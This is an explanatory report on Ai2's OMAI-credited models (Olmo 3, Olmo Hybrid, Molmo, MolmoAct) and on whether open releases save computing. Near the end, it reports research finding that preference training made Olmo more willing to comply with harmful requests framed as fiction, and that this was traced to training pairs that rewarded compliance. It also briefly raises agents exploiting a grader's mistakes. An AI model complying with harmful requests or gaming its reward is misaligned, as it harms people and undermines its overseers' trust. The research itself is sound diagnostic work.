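*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, which acknowledges award 2413244, is the best evidence of B300s in use. Ai2's engineers ran their largest speed tests on 512 of these GPUs at once.

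The report doesn't name the cluster, but Ai2 isn't known to have another one with these GPUs. If this was the OMAI cluster, it has at least 512 GPUs. Ai2's general description of its clusters allows for anywhere from 88 to 1,024, so this would rule out the lower part of that range.

These tests didn't produce usable models. The main speed measurements used random routing, so the models weren't learning which expert should handle what. The engineers also stopped some runs as soon as they had their measurements, and Ai2's tracking system could then record a run as "crashed". The work on B300s did produce the training software, Olmo-core 3, which other groups can use.

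The same technical report describes two longer pretraining runs, both for mixture-of-experts models. One model has 23.1 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active, and trained on about 2.07 trillion tokens. The engineers used this run to study how the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, should change as the amount of text per step grows. Training took roughly 4 × 10²² operations. At the speed Ai2 measured for a somewhat larger model, 128 B300s could do that in four or five days. The same number of H100s could do it in about two weeks. The engineers don't specify which chips they used.

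The other model is larger. Going by the dimensions in the report, its experts alone have about 38 billion parameters, more than all of Olmo 3 32B. One version of the run continued past 81,000 steps, and the engineers describe it as part of Ai2's "production pretraining project". It may be an early version of the next Olmo or a trial run for it. The report again doesn't specify the hardware, and the run used older methods of dividing the model among GPUs, not the new ones that Ai2 tested on the B300s.

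## How the credited models work

Whatever Ai2 trains next will probably build on Olmo 3, the first family of language models it credits to OMAI.

### Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues call the path from raw text to finished model the "model flow". The three stages before post-training produce a base model, and the path then splits into three branches. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are for research on reinforcement learning. Ai2 published the material for each stage separately, so a researcher can start from almost any point.

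| Stage | What the model trains on | What Ai2 released |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and academic papers | the mix, the larger pool behind it, a small sample, checkpoints |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, with many mathematics and code problems | the mix, a pool of 2 trillion tokens, a sample of 10 billion, checkpoints |
| Long context | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B), including long documents | the mix, a pool of 640 billion tokens, checkpoints |
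| Think | worked reasoning, preference pairs, reinforcement-learning problems | the data for each step, models of both sizes |
| Instruct | short answers and calls to outside tools, then the same kinds of steps | the data for each step, models of both sizes |
| RL-Zero | reinforcement-learning problems only | the problems, 7B models for each subject |

The 7-billion-parameter model went through the whole pretraining mix once, while the team stopped the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion tokens. Much of the work in pretraining was choosing the text. The web contains many copies of the same documents, so the team wrote software that finds duplicates across trillions of tokens. The team then repeated some of the best documents. The most unusual source was a huge collection of academic PDFs, which Ai2's olmOCR tool converts to plain text.

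Midtraining uses less than 2 percent as much text as pretraining, but in tests by Merrill and colleagues, the 7B model's average mathematics score rose from 23.3 to 59.8 during this stage, and its code score from 19.6 to 32.1. The team had picked the midtraining data to improve those skills, so some of the gain could reflect tuning to familiar tests. But scores also rose on mathematics and coding tests that the team had not used during development. The midtraining data also includes some instructions and written-out reasoning, to prepare the model for post-training.

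In the first two stages, the model processes at most 8,192 tokens at once. Extending this limit in the long-context stage requires long documents. The PDFs helped because 4.5 million of them are longer than 32,000 tokens. The extension lowered the 7B model's mathematics score from 59.8 to 54.6.

The Think branch starts with long examples of worked reasoning. For the preference pairs in the second step, the team took the better answers from Qwen 3 32B and the worse ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Nathan Lambert of the Olmo team writes in his newsletter Interconnects that the model probably learns more from the difference between the two answers than from the quality of the better one (*Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, 2025). Such unequal models provide a very consistent difference.

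This limits how far anyone can trace Olmo 3's behavior. Ai2 has published the pairs, but Alibaba has not published the training data for the Qwen models that wrote them. The worked examples also come partly from other companies' models, some of them closed. A researcher who traces a habit of Olmo 3 Think to its post-training data may find that it came from a Qwen model and be unable to trace it further.

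The last step is reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares the attempts. If all of them succeed or all fail, the model can't learn from the comparison, so the program keeps generating attempts until it has a full batch of useful ones. Ai2 continued the same run for three weeks to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* post, this raised the model's scores by more than 5 points on the AIME mathematics contest and more than 20 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

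Instruct models go through similar training steps with shorter answers. RL-Zero models skip the examples and preference pairs and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture. This makes it easier to see what reinforcement learning does alone.

These are the average scores of the 32B base model and some of its competitors:

| | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Apertus 70B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
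|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 49.3 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| Code | 39.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 48.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 74.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| Other multiple choice | 85.6 | 84.5 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| Written answers | 79.8 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 68.5 |

*All but Qwen 2.5 are fully open models.*

Olmo 3 was far ahead of Marin and Apertus in mathematics and code, and about level with Marin in the other areas. K2-V2, from the open-model project LLM360, has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo 3 and beats it by 11 points in mathematics. That result comes from a version released in January 2026, two months after Olmo 3, so Ai2's claim to have the strongest fully open base models may well have been true when Ai2 made it.

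Olmo 3.1 Think came close to Qwen 3 32B overall, although Alibaba trained Qwen on about six times as many tokens. Olmo's biggest lead was on IFBench, where it scored 68.1 to Qwen's 37.3. But Ai2 created IFBench and trained Olmo specifically to follow precise instructions, so the 31-point lead is weaker evidence of general ability than it appears. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen led 67.3 to 57.5, which is a weakness for a project meant to serve scientists.

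All these scores are now out of date. Alibaba has moved on to Qwen 3.8, while Olmo 3.1 is still Ai2's flagship language model. The newest Olmo release, Olmicro, is for studying how small models learn and doesn't compete with Olmo 3.1.

### Olmo Hybrid

In a transformer, the standard kind of language model, attention compares each token with every token before it. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one ten times as long needs about 50 million, a hundred times as many. The model also stores numbers for every earlier token while it writes, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

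Olmo 3 avoids much of this computation with sliding windows. In three of every four layers, a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. In the other layers, it can attend to the whole text. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the sliding-window ones with Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear recurrent layer.

A recurrent layer reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size grid of numbers, called its state, at every token. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes the state as a summary of everything that came before. In Olmo Hybrid, the state takes up about 1 megabyte per layer, however long the text is. A sliding-window layer needs about 16 megabytes once its window is full, and a full-attention layer needs about 128 megabytes at 32,000 tokens, even with a common memory-saving design.

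For each token, the layer calculates a value v to store and a key k to store it under. It updates the state like this:

new state = α × old state × (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

The number α, between 0 and 1, makes old information fade. The part in parentheses changes what the layer has stored under similar keys, by an amount that depends on β, also between 0 and 1. I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it leaves the state unchanged. The last term adds the new value. The layer reads from the state by multiplying it by a query, which returns the values whose keys resemble the query.

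The 2 in this formula lets the layer track things that change places. For the key (1, −1)/√2, with β close to 1, the part in parentheses swaps two columns of the state. Without the 2, it would replace both columns with their average, erasing the difference between them.

The update is linear in the old state, so a GPU doesn't have to work through a training text one token at a time. Older recurrent networks required this, which made them slow to train.

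A hybrid model can solve some problems that neither recurrent layers nor attention layers can solve alone. Suppose a program contains a long list of zeros and ones and five variables, each holding a position in the list. The program swaps the variables many times and then looks up the entry at the first variable's position. A recurrent layer can track the swaps, but a long enough list won't fit in its state. Attention can find the right entry, but a fixed number of attention layers can't track an unlimited number of swaps. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers can track the swaps and an attention layer can then look up the entry.

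Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve this problem for lists and swap sequences of any length, and that neither kind of layer can do so alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that the proof that attention fails depends on a conjecture in complexity theory, which was unproven when both papers came out. Experiments with small models matched the theory: the hybrid got nearly every answer right at every difficulty tested, while the pure transformer and the pure recurrent model got worse as the problems grew. Without the factor of 2, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57 percent at 128 swaps, where guessing would give 50 percent.

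#### Why it might learn more from each token

Few people need a language model to track swapped variables, but Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation for why this ability should help with ordinary text. They treat language as a large collection of small skills, each of which a model learns after seeing enough examples. If the model's design suits a skill, a small part of the network can represent it. Otherwise the model has to memorize many separate cases, which takes more examples. A model whose design suits more skills should therefore learn more from the same text.

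But in their own results on ordinary language, hybrids without the factor of 2 learned about as well as those with it, although they were much worse at tracking swaps. The benefit may therefore come from something other than tracking, such as more stable training. Ai2 later analyzed individual tokens and found that hybrids had a particular advantage on open-class words, such as nouns and verbs, but suggested only that this was "perhaps" related to tracking.

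Test results support mixing layers whether or not the explanation is right. In trials with models of up to 1 billion parameters, the 3:1 hybrid predicted test answers better than a pure transformer or a pure recurrent model. It also did slightly better than 1:1 and 7:1 hybrids. Spreading the attention layers evenly worked better than putting most of them in the middle.

#### The "two times" claim

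In the main experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained the 7B model Olmo Hybrid with nearly the same data and settings as Olmo 3 7B. They compared the two models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, at points throughout training. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy with 49 percent fewer tokens, which is the source of the "two times" figure.

When Merrill and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text, Olmo Hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens. Ai2 concluded in its March 2026 newsletter that people can train a model "to the same capability with half the data", but this is too broad because it is based on one other test.

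They also trained smaller models of seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each after five different amounts of text. They then fitted a standard formula to the results:

loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Loss is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents α and β are unrelated to the α and β in the state update. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the clearest difference was in B, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid.

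That is a difference of only 12 percent, but loss falls so slowly with more data that the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to make up for it, if everything else were equal. Using the full formula, Merrill and colleagues estimate that it would need about 1.3 times as many at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 times at 7 billion and 1.9 times at 70 billion.

The last estimate is far beyond the sizes tested. The formula predicted the final loss of the 7B hybrid to within 0.3 percent, which is encouraging, but the uncertainty in the fits is large compared with the difference between the designs. For a training run of 10²² operations, the estimated advantage in loss is 0.04, and the 95 percent interval includes zero.

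#### Where the gain is smaller

By the end of base training, Olmo Hybrid led in every category, but often not by much:

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Other multiple choice | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Written answers | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| Finding information in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |

Only part of the large gain on long texts comes from the new layers, because Ai2 also changed how it adapted the model to long documents. With the method Ai2 used for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the new layers account for about 6 of the 14 points.

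After post-training, the hybrid kept its lead in general knowledge but fell behind on long reasoning. Once trained on preference pairs, it scored 10.1 on the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 23.5 for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues had reused most of the data prepared for Olmo 3, and they expect data chosen for the hybrid to help.

Olmo Hybrid was also hard to run. A standard optimization for generating text introduced small rounding errors, which built up in the model's state from one token to the next. Without the optimization, Olmo Hybrid generated text at only 50 to 90 percent of Olmo 3's speed. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers seems to solve the problem, and similar problems should become rarer as more software supports hybrids.

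Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists several earlier hybrid models, including Qwen 3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. Ai2's new contribution was to compare its hybrid carefully with a nearly identical transformer, which is hard to do without the original training data. Ai2 has kept the hybrid design for Olmicro.

### Molmo 2

Molmo 2 answers questions about pictures and videos, and it can show where in them it found the answer. It consists of a vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, and a language model, which processes those numbers along with the text. The encoder divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A connecting component then combines each group of four squares into one visual token, or each group of nine for video, because a video contains many more images.

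The model normally samples two video frames per second, up to 384 frames, which covers a little over three minutes. In an hour-long video, it samples about one frame every nine seconds, so it can easily miss a short event.

If someone asks how many times a robot grasps a red block, Molmo 2 can use video pointing to return a point for each grasp, with its time and position in the frame. The number of points gives the count, and a person can check each one. In tracking, the model follows an object through the video and repeatedly gives its position under the same identification number. It can then tell two similar objects apart, or recognize one that disappears behind something and comes back.

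Few existing datasets covered these skills, so Ai2 made nine new ones. People wrote or labeled five of them, and software generated the other four.

| Dataset | Made by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | people | detailed descriptions of 104,000 videos |
| AskModelAnything | people | 140,000 questions and answers about videos |
| VideoPoint | people | over 650,000 pointing requests for 280,000 videos |
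| VideoTrack | people | 15,000 descriptions of objects to track |
| MultiImageQA | people | 72,000 questions and answers about sets of images |
| CapQA | software | 1 million questions and answers based on video descriptions |
| SubtitleQA | software | 300,000 questions and answers that also use speech |
| MultiImagePoint | software | over 470,000 pointing and counting examples |
| SynMultiImageQA | software | 188,000 examples with charts, tables and documents |

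For the video descriptions, Ai2 asked people to speak instead of type, because they mention more details when they talk. Software transcribed and tidied the recordings, and Ai2's older Molmo model added details from single frames. The finished descriptions average 924 words, compared with 280 in an earlier dataset written with the help of GPT.

*Molmo2* presents all this as data made without copying from closed models. That is true of the models that look at images, but a closed language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped with AskModelAnything. It drafted answers from written descriptions of the videos, and people then accepted them or asked for changes.

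#### How 8 billion parameters beat 72 billion

In its launch post for the cluster, Ai2 says the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo "on key benchmarks". *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes scores for both. On Point-Bench, which tests pointing in photographs, Molmo 2 scored 68.7 and the original Molmo scored 63.8. On PixMo-Points, another pointing test, they scored 85.2 and 74.5, respectively.

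The older, larger model still won some tests. Ai2's *Molmo 2* reports that it did better on InfoQA, and it was also better at the part of Point-Bench about how to use objects. But the new model has one-ninth of the parameters and takes far less computing to run, so even matching the older one would have been useful. The two models are more than a year apart, and Ai2 changed both the language model and the training data in between, so the comparison shows the overall improvement but not which change mattered most.

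Molmo 2 also did well against much larger closed models of its time. On Ai2's video-pointing test, it scored 38.4, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.0. The score combines how many of the right objects a model finds with how many of its points are correct. Ai2 built this test from the same kind of data it used for training, and the other models had not been trained on its format, so the gap probably exaggerates the difference in visual ability. In counting, where the answer is just a number, Gemini was slightly ahead, 37.1 percent to 35.5 percent. Molmo 2 was weaker on long videos, partly because Ai2 had few of them to train on.

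Ai2 built the 4B and 8B versions of Molmo 2 on Qwen 3 language models, whose pretraining data is secret, so the best-performing version isn't fully open in the strict sense. Only the 7B version uses Olmo. It scored 66.5 on Point-Bench, higher than the old 72B model.

### MolmoPoint

Molmo 2 indicates a location by writing its coordinates as text. MolmoPoint, whose paper acknowledges OMAI's NSF award, instead selects one of the visual tokens it has already processed.

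Suppose a photograph is 840 pixels wide and 560 high, and someone asks the model to point to the handle of a mug. The center of the handle is 437 pixels from the left and 243 from the top. For simplicity, assume the model reads the photograph at full size, as a grid of 30 by 20 visual tokens that each cover 28 by 28 pixels.

With text coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the right answer is "520 434". The model writes this one digit at a time, using eight tokens including spaces. The digits are unrelated to how the handle looks, and the model has to learn how positions correspond to numbers in images of every shape and size.

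MolmoPoint needs three tokens, each of which narrows down the location:

1. The first selects the visual token that contains the handle. It is in the 16th column and 9th row, and covers the pixels from 420 to 448 across and 224 to 252 down.
2. The second selects one of the four squares that make up this visual token. The handle is in the lower right one, which starts at 434 across and 238 down.
3. The third selects one of nine positions in that square. The best is on the left in the middle row, with its center at about 436 across and 245 down.

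The result is about two pixels from the center of the handle. Text coordinates could be more precise here, because each step on the scale is less than a pixel. But MolmoPoint's method is easier to learn, because if a visual token already contains the information "mug handle", the model only has to produce a query that matches it, much as attention does.

The model stops by selecting a "no more points" option. When Clark and colleagues removed this option, the share of videos for which the model produced far too many points rose from 3.6 to 10.3 percent.

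They compared the two methods on models with almost the same training:

| Test | Text coordinates | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Bench (photographs) | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| PixMo-Points (photographs) | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (computer screens) | 52.3 | 60.2 |
| OSWorld-G (computer screens) | 66.1 | 70.0 |
| Ai2's video-pointing test | 38.4 | 36.2 |

*The computer-screen scores are for versions with extra training on screenshots.*

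The improvement was largest on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the images are large and the buttons are tiny. Dividing these images into more pieces than in training raised MolmoPoint's score slightly, to 61.1. The scores of models that wrote coordinates fell below 10 percent, presumably because they could no longer match numbers to parts of the image. MolmoPoint also learned from less data, and was about 20 points ahead after training on 8,192 pointing examples.

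The results for video are mixed. MolmoPoint's score on the automatic test fell, but people comparing its answers with Molmo 2's preferred MolmoPoint in 188 cases and Molmo 2 in 130, with 152 ties. MolmoPoint was clearly better at tracking. Some of that improvement came from new training data, but in a smaller experiment, removing the new pointing method lowered the tracking score by 4.6 points.

Ai2 called these results state of the art. In March 2026 that was true for pointing in photographs, although people score higher, at 89.1 on Point-Bench. On computer screens, MolmoPoint led only among fully open models, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 72.7 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

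Molmo 3 is the current version of the family. Ai2 reports that replacing MolmoPoint's method with text coordinates made the model worse. Molmo 3 can also outline whole objects, estimate how far away they are and find the same spot in photographs taken from different angles. In Ai2's tests, it was better than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at estimating the distance to a point. Both are far larger general-purpose systems, so Ai2's small models can still lead on skills they are directly trained for.

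### Search agents

A search agent answers a question by searching, reading what it finds and deciding what to look for next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it makes each attempt separately. If every attempt at a hard question fails, the training program can't distinguish the ones that came closer. In the method that Ai2 credits to OMAI, the agent reflects on what it did after a failed attempt and can use that reflection in the next one, so it is more likely to explore something new than to repeat the same search. For example, it might note that it searched for a company under its current name, although the event in question happened before the name changed.

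This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which a model learns both how to answer and how to improve from one attempt to the next. Ai2 says the method doesn't need an external reward model, a separate AI model that grades the agent's work. That saves computing, and it means the agent can't learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. But the agent may misjudge why it failed, and a wrong reflection could mislead the next attempt. Several attempts per question also mean more searches, which were already the main bottleneck in training the original DR Tulu. Ai2's launch post gives no test results for the method, so its benefit is harder to judge than that of the other work on the list. Ai2's newest research agent is DR Tulu 2.

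### MolmoAct

MolmoAct applies the same kind of vision-language model to robots. Suppose the instruction is to put an apple on a plate. MolmoAct first uses the camera images to estimate how far away things are. Next it draws a path on the image from the robot's hand to the apple and on to the plate. A person can check and correct this path before the robot moves. Finally, the model produces commands that move the arm and open or close the hand. Language models predict tokens from a fixed list, but a robot can move by any distance, so a component called an action tokenizer converts between movements and tokens. The robot carries out a short movement, takes new images and repeats the process.

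The current version is MolmoAct 2, which Ai2 says runs up to 37 times faster than the first. Speed matters because a robot that waits too long between images acts on old information. Ai2 also released more than 700 hours of demonstrations with two-armed robots, over 30 times as much robot data as it had used for the first model. Ai2 hired the company Cortex AI to test MolmoAct 2 against four other models, and MolmoAct 2 came first on seven of eight two-armed tasks. A laboratory at Stanford's medical school has tried the model for routine steps in gene-editing experiments, such as moving samples between stations. The next version may use Molmo 3, which Ai2 has already tested as the basis for a robot-control model. It matched Qwen models of similar size on standard tasks and did better on tasks that required more spatial understanding.

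## Whether open releases make the computing go further

Many of the models Ai2 credits to OMAI are smaller than their competitors, and several already perform worse. Ai2's case for the project depends less on having the best model than on others reusing what it publishes. In its launch post, Ai2 argues that closed developers spend much of their computing on experiments they never share, so other laboratories have to repeat them. If a developer publishes its data, checkpoints and methods, including what it learned from failed trials, others can skip that work. Ai2 calls this a "multiplier effect", in which the same GPUs support more research.

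Open releases make the computing go further only if experiments make up a large part of a model's cost and other groups can avoid many of those experiments by using Ai2's releases. Ai2 has good measurements of the experiments but hardly any of the savings to other groups.

### Where the 82 percent comes from

At the launch, Ai2 cited an internal estimate that exploratory work takes up 82 percent of a training effort "in some cases". The number matches the result in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a study of one model, Olmo 3. The study added up the GPU time behind both sizes of the model to estimate its environmental impact. Co-author Noah Smith leads OMAI, and the paper acknowledges the project's NSF award.

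The final training runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million H100 GPU-hours counted, and development took the other 6.85 million, or 82.2 percent. Development included searches for good settings, comparisons of data mixtures, failed runs and ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributes.

| Stage | Final runs | Development | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
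| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68% |
| Midtraining, long context and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97% |
| Example answers | 21 | 278 | 93% |
| Preference pairs | 2 | 65 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 92% |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82% |

*Thousands of H100 GPU-hours.*

The development work alone would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about nine months. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole effort would cost $16.7 million, about six times the $2.75 million that Ai2 quotes for training the 32-billion-parameter model once.

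Morrison, Smith and Strubell say all of this work ran on Jupiter, Ai2's older cluster in Austin. The networking details in the Olmo 3 report suggest that at least part of it ran on Augusta. Both clusters use H100s, so the count is the same either way.

The 82 percent figure excludes 4.9 million hours on Frontier, a US Department of Energy supercomputer where Ai2 generated synthetic training data. Frontier's AMD chips are less powerful than H100s, so adding the two kinds of hours together would not give a meaningful total. Carbon emissions allow a rough comparison. Development caused about 2,757 of the 4,079 tonnes from development, final runs and data generation combined, or 68 percent.

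### Other estimates of development computing

Ai2's earlier models needed proportionally less experimentation. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) studied Olmo models with up to 13 billion parameters and attributed 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41 percent, to development. The 2026 paper gives this share as about 50 percent of total computing, which seems to be a mistake. In the 2025 paper, 50 percent is the ratio of emissions from development (159 tonnes) to emissions from the final runs (312 tonnes), so development caused about a third of the two combined. Development's share of GPU-hours doubled between the two studies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the growth to the extra stages in the newer recipe, each of which needs its own experiments.

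Companies seem to spend similar proportions on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three AI companies' spending on R&D computing with the estimated cost of their final runs.

| Developer | Measure | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2, earlier Olmo models | GPU-hours | 41% |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 82% |
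| OpenAI, 2024 | spending | 90% |
| MiniMax, 2024–2025 | spending | 77% |
| Z.ai, 2024–2025 | spending | 88% |

The company figures are much less certain than Ai2's. Besides experiments on released models, they include synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. To estimate OpenAI's figures, the research organization Epoch AI combined press reports about spending with its own estimates of the final runs. It assumed, for example, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

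GPU-hours and dollars don't measure how much arithmetic the GPUs did. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting, so development's share of the arithmetic is probably smaller than its share of the time. Morrison, Smith and Strubell write that counting arithmetic would widen the gap, but this difference in efficiency should narrow it. Even so, the first half of Ai2's argument holds up well.

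### A worked example

Suppose an open project uses 100 units of computing, 82 on experiments and 18 on final runs. Five other groups building similar models would each otherwise use 100 units in the same way. If the project's releases let each group skip half of its experiments, each saves 41 units and all five save 205. Adding those savings to the original 100 units gives 305, a multiplier of about 3.

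The gain looks smaller across the whole field. Sharing cuts the six groups' total computing from 600 units to 395, so the field gets about 1.5 times as much from its computing. That figure can never exceed 5.6, however many groups take part, because even a group that skips every experiment needs 18 units for its own final run. The project's own multiplier has no such limit, because every additional group adds to it.

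Reuse also costs something. A group has to check that a published result holds for its own model and data, and usually has to adapt it. With that included:

units saved = groups × (82 × share of experiments avoided − cost of reuse)

Only groups that would otherwise have run the experiments count here.

| Groups | Share avoided | Cost of reuse per group | Units saved | Project's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
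| 5 | 50% | 0 | 205 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 20% | 5 | 57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 11.4 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5% | 5 | −4.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | any | any | 0 | 1.00 |

If reuse costs 5 units, a group has to avoid at least 6 percent of the experiments to break even.

The number of groups may be the weakest assumption. A university laboratory with eight GPUs would need almost a century to repeat Olmo 3's development, so it would never have tried. Ai2's releases may be extremely useful to it, but they don't save it 6.85 million GPU-hours. Only groups that train large models themselves could save a lot of computing, and there are far fewer of them.

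Those groups can also learn from Marin, which publishes its work too, and from closed companies, whose results don't stay entirely private. Denain and Wu mention papers, rumors and training on the output of other companies' models. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Developers that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6 percent, compared with OpenAI's 9.6, which fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent hardly does. Without MiniMax's video models, whose cost is very uncertain, its share could be as low as 12 percent. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

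Full openness also has to save more computing than open weights alone would. Anyone who starts from a finished open-weight model such as Qwen already avoids pretraining. Ai2 also releases the data, the checkpoints and a record of what its researchers tried. The failures in that record are important because a finished recipe shows only what worked. Ai2 says it publishes ablations on Hugging Face, but its launch post gives no figure for how much of its development work is public.

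At least one group has clearly built on an Ai2 design. For a national project on Danish language models, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark took FlexOlmo, an Ai2 architecture for modular models, and replaced most of its full-size components with much smaller ones so the model can run on consumer hardware. They presumably avoided some design work, though Ai2 doesn't estimate how much computing this saved.

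### What outside researchers have done with Olmo

#### Facts that work in only one direction

A language model may accept that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but reject the claim that Raul has a sibling named Diego. He, He and colleagues (*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, 2025) suspected that this difference depends on how often each name appears in the training text. They counted the names in Dolma, an 11-terabyte text collection that Ai2 had published for training Olmo. Their compressed index of Dolma cut the time needed to count 100 names from 20 hours to 20 minutes.

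They then took facts from Wikidata about relations that work both ways, such as marriage, and asked Olmo 2 32B about each fact in both directions. They tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names and counted a fact as recognized if the model accepted any of them.

When one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's at most 1,000 times, the model recognized 71 percent of the marriages if the question started with the common name, but only 45 percent if it started with the rare one. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. The effect was also weak for places that border each other, a category where the model did poorly in general.

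This is a correlation, since He and colleagues didn't train models on text with different name counts. Dolma was also only part of Olmo 2's training data, most of which came from a newer web collection. They also used the Dolma counts to test Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training data is secret, and found the same pattern. So the study needed a large public sample of the kind of text models train on, but may not have needed Olmo's exact data. It came out five months before the OMAI award, so it is evidence for Ai2's openness in general, not for OMAI.

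#### Drug names

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, studied Olmo 3, which Ai2 does credit to OMAI. Many drug names have a standard ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. A model can therefore produce a plausible description of an unfamiliar drug from the name's ending alone. Models described dimicillin, a drug the researchers made up, as an antibiotic that treats bacterial infections.

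Researchers measured how likely the model was to choose the right definition for 653 real drugs when they changed the beginning of the name, the ending or both. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for ampicillin and 0.7 for dimicillin, which has an invented beginning and the real ending. It is 0.3 with the real beginning and an invented ending, and 0.2 with both invented. The full name then raises the probability by 0.7 over a wholly invented name. The real ending alone raises it by 0.5, or 71 percent of that gain, so the model in this example relies mostly on the ending.

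In the multiple-choice test, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct relied mainly on the ending of the name for 18 percent of the drugs. For another 59 percent, its response to the real name was not reliably different from its response to a nonsense word. When the questions resembled those of ordinary users, the shares were 12 and 51 percent.

The team then searched Olmo 3's training data with infini-gram, an Ai2 tool that counts exact phrases in huge text collections. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the rarer a drug was in the data, the more the model depended on the ending of its name. This was the step that needed open training data. Mo and colleagues ran the tests with invented names on ten models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI, and examined the internals of Qwen 2.5 as well as Olmo 3.

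#### Side effects of preference training

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, developed a way to predict which behaviors a set of preference pairs will strengthen before training. Ai2 (2026) describes how the company tested this on Olmo. Preference training had made the model more capable, but also more willing to answer harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request. It then tested changes to the data meant to fix this without losing the other improvements.

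The method also showed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. Researchers would have been unlikely to test for this change.

Goodfire needed the individual pairs for this, and it used Ai2's checkpoints and training recipes to compare its altered versions with the official models. It also used the dataset, Dolci, to train base models other than Olmo, including Llama 3.1 8B.

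Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, had already traced a different harmful behavior to the preference data for Olmo 2 and confirmed the cause by retraining with modified data. But fixing a model this way doesn't always work. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments on broad behaviors that a midtrained Olmo model learned from example answers. The researchers removed the examples that several methods, including variants of Goodfire's, had identified as responsible, and retrained the model. This often worked less well than removing examples at random. They could find this out only because they had the training data and a checkpoint to restart from.

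Starting from the midtrained checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saves, in theory, the roughly 240,000 GPU-hours it took to train, worth $480,000 at $2 each. But few teams studying side effects would have paid for that training themselves, and these hours belong to the final run, not to the 82 percent. The studies are therefore good evidence that openness makes new research possible, but weak evidence that it saves other developers from running experiments.

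### Why downloads don't measure reuse

According to AI Engineer's profile *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, Ai2 reported more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets as of August 2026. That is an average of almost 2 million a month since spring 2024. Also in August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and exempted its files from the usual limits on download traffic. This helps people who want a whole dataset or hundreds of checkpoints.

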